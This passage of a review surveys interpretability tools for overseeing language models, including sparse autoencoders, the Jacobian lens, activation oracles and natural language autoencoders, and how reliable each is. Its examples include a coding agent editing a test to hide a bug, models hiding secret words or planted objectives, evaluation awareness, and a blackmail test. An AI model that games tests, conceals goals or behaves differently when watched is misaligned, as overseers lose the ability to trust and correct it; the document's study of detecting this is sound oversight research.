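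They correct for this by subtracting the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Two Gemma 2 models, in which the dominant direction is weaker, had little of the problem even without the correction. But across whole dictionaries, only 44–68% of features recurred even after the correction. An overseer should therefore check whether a second SAE also finds a feature before relying on it.

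### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs could do a practical job better than simpler methods. The job was to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers kept some jailbreaks out of the training data and expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to handle those better, because it would have less opportunity to learn irrelevant patterns.

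They found instead that an ordinary linear probe generalized better, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar requests. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, *b* + *Dz*, to find out whether the SAE was losing information. These probes did worse on the new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations, so some of the relevant information was in *e*. Smith and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the poor results. The dictionary may be missing important directions, the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.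 Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

The SAE did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, whereas the harmless set included questions. The researchers fixed the data, which presumably improved the linear probe as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) weakens even this result somewhat, since it reports finding similar dataset flaws with simple methods that need no SAE.

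After these and similar results from other groups, the DeepMind team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (December 2025), the team still regards SAEs as powerful for discovering things nobody specified, including a hidden goal planted in a model, but recommends building a dataset when there is a clear thing to study. The team has also continued to work on SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, with training changes that reduce absorption and prevent features that are active almost everywhere.

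If an overseer already knows that the danger is cheating on tests, a feature list seems to be a poor substitute for a probe trained to detect it. The negative results seem to be much weaker evidence against feature lists when the overseer doesn't know what to look for.

### Words from the model's own vocabulary

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which produces a list of words without learning a dictionary or guessing labels. The lens ties each direction to one token in the model's vocabulary from the start.

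Suppose someone changes an activation slightly at layer ℓ and token *t*. The change passes through the later layers and shifts the final activation at that token and at those that follow. A matrix called the Jacobian gives the size and direction of the shift. The researchers average this matrix over token positions and 1,000 ordinary prompts:

*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*], with *t*′ ≥ *t*.

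To read an activation, they multiply it by *J*_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last step, which normalises the result and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, *W*_U, to get a score for every token:

lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ)).

The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to say, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens returned "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In a model that had learned to write malicious code, it returned "secretly" and "trick".

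No labelling model comes between the activation and these words, which removes one source of error. The words still need interpreting. If "fake" ranked high during the coding agent's edit, the agent might be faking a repair, or it might suspect that the task is a fake set up to test it. The scores also measure how disposed the model is to say a word, not how much its current computation depends on the concept.

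The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, although extensions handle some longer phrases. The words it produces are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and they become predictions of the next token in the last few. Most of what a model represents lies outside the small set of directions the lens identifies as strongly active.

*R-lens* (2026) changed how the Jacobians are computed, which gives clearer words in early layers and detects some relevant concepts that the original lens misses. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It includes this change, and it also sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly serve to discard the noisy ones. A final filter removes words judged spurious. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that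 the J++ lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. The filter makes the list easier to read, but it could also hide a word that an auditor would want to see.

### A shared dictionary for many models

Each new model normally needs a new SAE, and someone has to label and check all its features again. In July 2026 Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, proposed to do most of this work once. They train a single dictionary, the atlas, on several reference models together, and label its features. When a new model arrives, they run it and the reference models on the same text, and fit only a linear map, *D*★, from the atlas's strengths, *z*_A, to the new model's activations, *h*★. The auditor gets two lists. The first describes how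 strongly the new model's activations depend on each feature already in the atlas. The second comes from a fresh SAE trained on the remainder,

*r* = *h*★ − *D*★*z*_A,

and is meant to contain whatever sets the new model apart from the reference models.

To test the second list, Wu and Che planted hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert, in a Mistral and a Qwen model. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. Intervening on it stopped the planted behaviour completely and left matched controls unchanged. On Mistral, where they compared other methods, neither an ordinary SAE nor a dictionary shared by two models ranked the planted objective first.

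This result is promising for auditors, who usually have little idea where to start. But the planted objectives were narrow and odd, and the atlas reconstructs new models' activations rather poorly. It left 59% of the variance unexplained in Mistral and 73% in Qwen, so the second list has to cover much more than a few peculiarities. Massive activations may again account for part of the unexplained variance, since Wu and Che found them the hardest to reconstruct, especially in Qwen.

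In the first list, the strengths *z*_A on a transcript come from the reference models, so an active atlas feature may reflect how those models process the text rather than how the audited model does. Wu and Che therefore count an active feature as evidence only with further support, such as a response to intervention. An atlas also can't flag a fault as unusual if all the reference models share it.

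### Testing a line by changing it

Intervention is the best available check on a feature list. To test "making an error message disappear", a researcher can set its strength from 3.7 to zero and let the agent continue. The obvious method is to replace the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, but that also deletes *e*, and the missing information might change the agent's behaviour by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the error:

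*h*′ = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*),

where *z*′ is the edited list of strengths. If the agent now repairs the function, and equally large changes to unrelated features have no such effect, the feature probably influences the decision. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with the Jacobian lens. They suppressed words linked to the recognition of a test, such as "fake" and "fictional", and some malicious behaviour appeared that the model had not shown before.

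Even a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway the model didn't use without the edit. A model may also rely on a feature and still behave normally without it, because another pathway takes over.

A feature list doesn't show whether the agent wants something or believes it, and an intervention can't show this either. Suppose that removing the feature "making an error message disappear" stops the agent from editing the test. The overseer has learned that the feature matters to the edit, but not whether the agent wanted to hide a bug or believed that the test was wrong.

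## How reliable are written explanations of activations?

A written explanation can state what a feature list leaves open, such as whether the coding agent wanted to hide a bug or believed that the test was wrong. But the explanation may be false, and readers can't tell from the wording. There are two main ways to produce these explanations. One is to train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The other is to train it to describe an activation in enough detail that a second model can rebuild the activation from the text.

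### Answering questions about an activation

Training a model to describe activations requires examples with correct descriptions, which nobody can write by looking at the activations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) instead produces activations whose content is partly known. The researchers instruct a model to behave in some way, such as acting like a pirate, and record its activations during a conversation. A language model that can see the instruction writes questions and answers about the behaviour. The researchers then fine-tune another model, the decoder, to give the same answers from only the questions and the activations.

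An activation oracle is a decoder with broader training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) kept the questions about instructions and added two tasks. In one, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the other, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activation. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. The full training set had about a million examples.

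The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each activation. In an early layer, the researchers add the target model's activation, *v*, to the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, *h*, after scaling *v* to the same length:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖.

Training an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model took 90 GPU-hours. An overseer can then use it somewhat like a probe, asking about new properties without collecting labelled examples of them.

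The oracles' answers are often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave the models only a name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. With three open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. With Claude Haiku 3.5, they were right 35% of the time. Some of the errors may have occurred because the facts were hard to find in the activations, but the oracles had not been trained to express uncertainty, so they often answered anyway. High scores on other benchmarks should also be interpreted cautiously, because *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that such methods can pass some of them without access to the target model's internals.

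In its summary of the work on oracles, Anthropic warns that an oracle might make inferences the model hasn't made. For example, a model's activations may encode several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion. The oracle might draw that conclusion itself and report that the model believes the user is Irish. A linear probe is less likely to do this because it can only compute a weighted sum. With the coding agent, an oracle might combine "the test file is changing" and "the function is still broken" and report an intention to deceive that the agent never formed.

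### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The verbalizer doesn't see the transcript. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the passages and outputs a vector, which should be close to the original activation.

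Neither copy works at first. The verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it outputs nonsense. To give both copies a warm start, the researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" where each text ends. They then train the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the description.

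Joint training follows. The verbalizer writes an explanation *z* of an activation *h*, the reconstructor turns it into a vector *R*(*z*), and both models learn to reduce the reconstruction loss:

*L* = E‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

The reconstructor can learn from this error directly, by ordinary regression, but gradients can't pass through the text to the verbalizer, so the researchers train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. In the open-model versions, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes those with a smaller error more likely. A penalty for differing too much from the warm-start model helps keep the text readable.

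To measure progress, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the loss with that of a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation, *h̄*. The fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖².

An FVE of 0 means a reconstruction is no better than predicting the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The warm start typically reaches 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6–0.8, which left between a fifth and two fifths of the variance unexplained. The researchers scale every activation to the same length beforehand, which discards its magnitude. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

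An NLA can have a high FVE even when its text is false. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, warm-started an NLA on entirely implausible statements. After training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The reconstructor only needs to learn which activation goes with which sentences, and false sentences can work as well as true ones for this. If the text is true, that has to come from something other than reconstruction, mainly the warm start, which relies on Claude's guesses.

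### How many of the claims are false?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the claims about the text the model was reading, since those can be verified. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on general text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the verifiable claims from each explanation and compare them with the source. The NLA made false claims at a substantial rate, but they were seldom completely unrelated to the text. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage didn't name.

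Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about details such as names and quotations. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final token's explanation were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the explanations of earlier tokens. They advise reading explanations for themes, giving more weight to a specific claim when it recurs across tokens, and checking claims against the transcript where possible.

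The reconstructor offers a further check, but a weak one. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to judge single claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, although their smaller contribution to reconstruction suggests that training should gradually remove them. The quality of the writing declined over the same period.

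In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They also found that, for each of the four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims.

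In one example, the source gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that the passage is about somebody's real name, but it includes three wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. An overseer would learn the passage's theme from this explanation but would be misled by the names.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the models and counting methods differ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues judged only verifiable claims, while Lek and colleagues split the whole explanation into claims and counted as unsupported any that the preceding text neither states nor implies. That would presumably include correct guesses about what the model will write next, so 75% isn't the share of claims that are false. The explanations also contain a lot of real information. A language model that read only an explanation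 from one of the released NLAs could pick the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Still, neither group found that training makes the claims more accurate.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the loss. An explanation is usually compatible with many activations, and the best the reconstructor can do is aim for their average, *μ*. With activations and reconstructions of length 1, the smallest possible expected loss is

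2 − 2‖*μ*‖.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The word "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the loss stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for the word.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation, and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" settles the matter and now earns a reward. The change reduced unsupported claims on all three models, with explanations that were about as informative as before:

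| Target model | Released NLA | Repeat of the standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Each percentage is the share of claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support. Even the lowest is too high for an overseer to accept a single claim without checking it. Flow-NLA still rewards text for helping to recover the activation, not for being true.

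All of these checks concern claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their results don't cover claims about the model's thinking, which can't be confirmed from a transcript. They report that SAE features generally agree with NLA explanations, although the explanations are often more specific. In case studies, they changed what a model wrote by editing an explanation and converting the edited version back into an activation.

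The rule about repetition may not carry over either. When the verbalizer invents a detail about the text, it may well invent a different one at the next token. It gave the singer three different names in one explanation. A false claim about motives could be more consistent across tokens. If the verbalizer has learned that people who edit tests are usually hiding something, it might produce that claim at every token of the edit. Ten matching explanations would then give the overseer hardly more evidence than one.

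### Does the model think it is being tested?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in use. Developers usually look for signs of this recognition in the model's written reasoning, but those signs can disappear while the recognition remains. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite tests by AISI on two versions of Claude. When the testers asked afterwards whether a conversation had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of conversations in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

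Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to try to measure unspoken awareness of being tested. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's response in each Opus 4.6 transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had a language model check whether the explanation referred to a test. They marked a transcript as aware if at least one explanation did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%.

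Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers tested the measure with three comparisons. In each, they changed something that should affect the belief and checked whether the measure moved in the right direction.

The researchers first compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the coding tool Claude Code, the NLA measure flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as a rough noise level and found awareness above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% for conversations that Claude.ai users had agreed to share for training.

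In the second comparison, the researchers added a vector to the model's activations that pushed the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. Measured awareness rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations. In the third, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

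Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the explanations contain information about test recognition that the model's own words don't. They are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. The added vector changes the activations that the NLA reads, so the second comparison shows that the NLA can detect that vector, which a probe could also do. The rewritten prompts differ from the originals in format, which the NLA can also detect. Some of the explanations counted as aware only mention a "GPQA-style question", a reference to a well-known set of hard science questions. A model might represent a student's homework that way without suspecting a test. Probes for cheating can confuse a topic with a belief, and the two flagged coding transcripts show the same confusion.

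The percentages also depend heavily on the rule for combining tokens. If each explanation had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, a transcript with 50 explanations would be flagged about 5% of the time, and one with 200 about 18%. With only 50 coding transcripts, the true noise level could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't regard the measure as calibrated and recommend it only for comparisons between evaluations or conditions. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the measure showed less awareness than the model expressed in its output. Random sampling had mostly missed the short passage where the model expressed suspicion, and even explanations of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it.

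Donnelly and colleagues built a model for which the right answer is approximately known. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its reply whenever it judges a prompt to be an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The sign tracks the idea of evaluation fairly well. When the system prompt stated that the model was being evaluated, the share of replies with the sign rose from 5% to 94% on one set of harmful requests. When the system prompt stated that the model was not being evaluated, the share fell below 1% on every dataset tested.

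They then tested whether other tools could predict the sign from activations taken before it appeared. The best activation oracle readout had a median AUROC of 0.632 across four benchmarks. The best probe reached 0.661, and the best version of the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into lists of words, reached 0.717. On one benchmark, all three were close to chance. These scores are inflated because each is the best of at least ten variants.

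The model in this setting reacts mostly to prompts that look like exam questions and hardly at all to suspicious requests, so it represents only one kind of test recognition. Donnelly and colleagues didn't try an NLA. Until someone does, the case for NLAs here depends on the three comparisons, without a direct check of individual transcripts.

### A question is also a hint

An oracle can give an overseer information about a specific concern, whereas an NLA may never mention it. In the earlier experiment with hidden hints, none of the explanations mentioned a hint that was present in the activations. So if an NLA's account of the coding agent doesn't mention deception, the overseer can't conclude that there was none.

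But an oracle can also pick up from a question what a good answer would look like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles and found that simple wording changes moved their scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Their questions included why the assistant had answered as it did and whether it had done so out of ethical concern. When they asked about a reply concerning electronic locks, an oracle produced a confident but irrelevant theory about memorable brand names. The researchers found such fabrications harder to spot than an NLA's because the oracle builds them around the question, so they look like answers.

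An unprompted statement is therefore stronger evidence. If an NLA's explanation includes the idea that the model thinks an English-speaking user is Russian, that idea probably came from the activation. An oracle that is asked whether the model thinks so may answer yes only because the question suggested it. An overseer using an oracle on the coding agent should ask why the agent is editing the file before asking whether it is hiding a bug, and should try several wordings of each question.

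Unprompted text seems to have a modest advantage in practice. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, language models had to identify the true account of a situation from a readout. They did somewhat better with an NLA's explanation of an activation than with an oracle's answer to one general request about the same activation. The two texts shared fewer than half of their concepts, so an auditor may learn more by reading both.

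It also helps to know how sure an oracle is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compares five ways of estimating this, using models with a secret word. If the auditor can list the possible words, having the oracle score each one was the most accurate method on every oracle and best separated right answers from wrong ones. For free text, the most reliable guide is how often the oracle gives the same answer in 20 attempts. Given some labelled cases, a rescaled probability from a single attempt works as well with a twentieth of the compute. A list of candidates is most practical when the auditor already has a good idea of what might be wrong. For the coding agent, an auditor might list "hiding a bug" and "correcting the test", but the true explanation might not be on the list.

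### Which tokens are worth reading?

An NLA for Claude generates about 500 tokens of text for each activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens, or roughly fifty novels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which tokens to explain, and by default many choose evenly spaced tokens or the last one.

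In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) looked for signals that could identify useful tokens before they are explained. They used the released NLAs, which write about 130 tokens per activation, to explain every token in four collections of transcripts, producing 4.7 million explanations. The transcripts contained planted instructions, attempts to extract an access code, lies, or a model hiding a secret word. A language model then judged whether each explanation was about the threat.

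They tried 13 signals from inside the model, such as its uncertainty about the next token and sudden changes in the activation, along with 234 combinations of them. A much simpler method usually did better. It looks only at where a token stands in the chat, for example in the user's message, in the model's reply, or among the formatting tokens between them. With this method, explaining 5% of the tokens was enough to find at least one relevant explanation nearly as often as explaining all of them:

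| Transcripts | Selected by place in the chat | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 99.5% | 76.1% |
| Hidden secret words | 95.8% | 59.4% |
| Attempts to extract an access code | 100% | 100% |

Each figure is a percentage of the success rate achieved by explaining every token. In the last row, most explanations were relevant, so any selection would have worked. For the transcripts with lies, the method reached only 81% because the evidence was spread over the whole conversation.

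The method has to learn from relevant explanations in similar transcripts. These transcripts were short, with median lengths between 74 and 264 tokens. A coding agent's transcript might be a thousand times longer, and the interesting edit could be anywhere in it. Torrielli and colleagues also count an explanation as a success if it is about the threat, even if it is wrong.

Explaining only 5% of the tokens also makes it harder to follow the advice to trust claims that recur. When Torrielli and colleagues required three relevant explanations per transcript, the result for secret words fell from 95.8% to 56.8%. An auditor could use the 5% to find a suspicious passage and then explain every token around it. This would take more compute, but it would at least show whether a claim recurs from one token to the next.

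### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Auditors often have a model and an earlier version of it, and want to know what the latest training did. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, run both versions on the same prompt, subtract one activation from the other, and give the verbalizer the difference:

Δ = *h*_new − *h*_old.

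The researchers tested the verbalizer with analogies. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the explanation mentioned "queen". The verbalizer had never seen a vector like this in training, so its description might have been meaningless. Over about 30,000 analogies, explanations at the most informative token named the right word 80 to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

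Descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the models fine-tuned to hide one. The most revealing tokens came before the user's message, so an auditor wouldn't need to find a prompt that provokes the behaviour. However, the NLAs' descriptions mentioned "book" for nearly every model, whatever its secret word, so the mention was weak evidence even for the model whose word was "book". An auditor who reads that a new model is hiding something about books should check whether the NLA's descriptions of other models mention books too.

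The approach depends on the old NLA still working on the new model. It did for most lightly fine-tuned models, with little or no loss in FVE. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, with FVE falling by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the hidden word. The NLA became unusable on a version of Qwen2.5-7B further trained on more than five trillion tokens, mostly code. A new model generation would presumably need a new NLA.

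Habits that an NLA learns during its warm start can also make its explanations less useful. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues examined models fine-tuned on bad advice, the explanations typically opened with a genre label, such as "blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. The agent reading them mistook the repeated label for the main finding, and the NLA did worse on average than an oracle. Further training on differences, with a reward for naming the hidden word, helped Qwen2.5-7B much more than Gemma-3-12B. On words absent from that training, the share of explanations naming the hidden word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

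## Can a model's internal states be reported as propositions?

A tool can read simple facts, such as "Greg lives in Italy", from a model's activations and report them as propositions. It is much harder to tell whether the model believes a proposition, wants it to be true or is only considering it, and that often matters more to an overseer.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that overseers need to know a model's propositional attitudes. These are stances towards propositions, such as believing that it will rain, wanting it to rain, or supposing that it will rain to work out what would follow. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the bridge is large", and consists of concepts, such as "bridge" and "large". A credence is a degree of belief, such as 0.25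 for rain today.

Suppose a tool finds the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a model. The model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and the list of concepts would be the same. Even the full proposition wouldn't show the model's attitude toward it. A model that represents "this group is often refused loans" may believe this happens or have it as a goal. For the coding agent, "the test passes while the function stays unrepaired" could be a goal, a prediction, or a shortcut it considers and rejects.

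Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested part of this argument on the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into lists of words. They point out that a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model. They tested simpler sentences, in which one person, such as a doctor, does something to another, such as a nurse. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, a linear probe on the full activation at the end of the sentence identified who acted on whom about 98% of the time. When the probe used only the part of the activation along the lens's 16 most active word directions, it was right 57 to 59% of the time, slightly less often than with a random part of the same size. An overseer who reads only the words could miss who is deceiving whom, even when the activation contains that information.

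But the 98% applies to pairs of people in the probe's training data. When Dawlah and colleagues trained it on some pairs and tested it on another, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell well below chance. The activations clearly contain the roles, but this probe did not learn a general way to read them. Removing the most active word directions made one of the three models worse at working out who did what, so the lens may capture something about roles in some models.

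### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers's goal is "thought logging", in which a second system examines a model's computations and lists its attitudes over time. In a small example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out Karl's beliefs and desires. Nobody has such complete knowledge of a person, but researchers can inspect every weight and activation of a neural network.

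A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at a given time, which a network encodes in its activations. Inactive attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, correspond to the weights. If an agent were disposed to cheat on difficult repairs, a log of its activations would therefore not show this to overseers while the repairs were easy.

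The log also requires an account of what makes an activation represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers describes two main kinds of theory. On the first, an activation represents cats if it carries information about cats, for example by occurring when cats are present. On the second, it represents cats if the system uses it that way, so that strengthening it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. Probes rely mostly on information, while interventions test how the system uses an activation. Theories based on information work better for perception, and theories based on use work better for abstract ideas, but few philosophers expect either kind to suffice alone.

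Chalmers finds that no existing method can produce a full log. Probes can detect whole propositions. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to detect whether there was a black tile on a given square. When they edited the activation to represent a white tile, the network's moves changed accordingly. But each proposition needs its own probe, and training it requires someone to know when the proposition is true. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used 1,053 probes for the state of a nine-by-nine number puzzle. Many were nearly perfect, but a software project has far more states than a puzzle. Probing also suits beliefs better than goals, because researchers rarely have independent information about a model's goals.

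SAEs are more open-ended, but they mostly identify concepts rather than propositions. Chalmers rules out every proposition having its own direction in the dictionary. Some features may not even correspond to concepts the model uses. A feature active whenever a model flatters its user might mark only a habit, since a model can flatter people without representing the idea of flattery.

Written step-by-step reasoning consists of sentences and may state goals and probabilities explicitly. Chalmers objects that it often misrepresents the process behind an answer and leaves out important attitudes. NLAs, which appeared the year after he raised this objection, write sentences from the model's activations, but those sentences are often unsupported. Chalmers expects research on reporting internal states as propositions to take decades.

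### From concepts to "Greg lives in Italy"

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) avoid training a separate probe for every proposition. With 50 names and 50 countries, there are 2,500 propositions about who lives where, but their method needs only one probe for names, one for countries and a way to match names with countries. They tested it on a model with 13 billion parameters, using passages about two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

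Suppose the passage is "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru." The first step is to find the concepts. For each country, the researchers average the activations associated with it and subtract the average over all countries, which gives one direction per country. The country probe then takes the dot product of each token's activation with every direction and picks the country with the highest result, or none if no result reaches a threshold. Similar probes find names, occupations and foods. These probes identify Greg, Laura, Italy and Peru, but not who lives in which country.

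The second step finds which concepts belong together. Earlier work had shown that an activation also contains a kind of tag, and that "Greg" and "Italy" have similar tags if the text connects them. To find the directions that hold these tags, the researchers measure how small changes to a name's activation and an attribute's activation jointly affect the model's answers about who has which attribute. Just 50 of 5,120 dimensions were enough. The strength of the connection between tokens *s* and *t* is

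*d*(*s*, *t*) = *h*_*s*ᵀ *U* *S*² *U*ᵀ *h*_*t*,

where the columns of *U* are the 50 directions and *S* weights them by their effect.

Finally, the tool matches each country, occupation and food with the name most strongly connected to it. It doesn't have to identify the verb, because in these passages a country always goes with "lives in". It outputs a list of statements such as `lives in (Greg, Italy)`.

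The researchers checked the 50 dimensions by swapping their contents between two people. The model then answered questions as if the people had exchanged countries, so these dimensions influence its answers.

The researchers developed the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. For comparison, they prompted the model with questions about each person. The overlap in the table is the number of propositions in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number in at least one of them.

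| Passage | Overlap, asking the model | Overlap, probes | Probes' list exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 55% |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 | 26% |
| Short stories after a planted instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 | 55% |
| Spanish translations, sabotaged model | 0.00 | 0.68 | 9% |

When the researchers replaced the 50 directions with random ones, the overlap on template sentences fell to 0.33. A tool that found every concept but attached half of the attributes to the wrong person would also score 0.33.

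The planted instruction, "Always answer the opposite," halved the overlap for the model's answers but left the probes' output unchanged. The researchers also sabotaged the model by training it to answer questions about Spanish passages wrongly, and the probes still recovered much of the content. These results are encouraging, but both attacks target how the model answers questions and probably do little to change how it processes the passage. The facts were also in the text, so any other reader could have found them there.

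The probes did worse on a test of gender bias. The passages stated the genders of two people, which sometimes went against the stereotypes for their occupations. The probes' outputs were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, which suggests that stereotypes had already affected how the model connected the facts.

None of the method's three steps detects negation, and the verb depends only on the type of attribute. "Greg has never lived in Italy" would presumably also become lives in (Greg, Italy). A probe of this kind for "kill" and "humans" would then report the same proposition for a threat and a prohibition, which bears directly on Chalmers's argument. The connections are also less clear with more people. In a passage about three, the measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

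*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in two 8-billion-parameter models, linear methods applied to a small subspace can recover which entity and which relation a token belongs to. A future probe might therefore be able to identify the verb, so that it need not be guessed from the attribute.

Facts that change over time look harder to report as propositions. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses passages in which the contents of several boxes change. Even in a 70-billion-parameter model, the activation at the final token didn't consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. A coding agent's transcript records many such changes, so a tool that reads only the latest activation may not find the project's current state.

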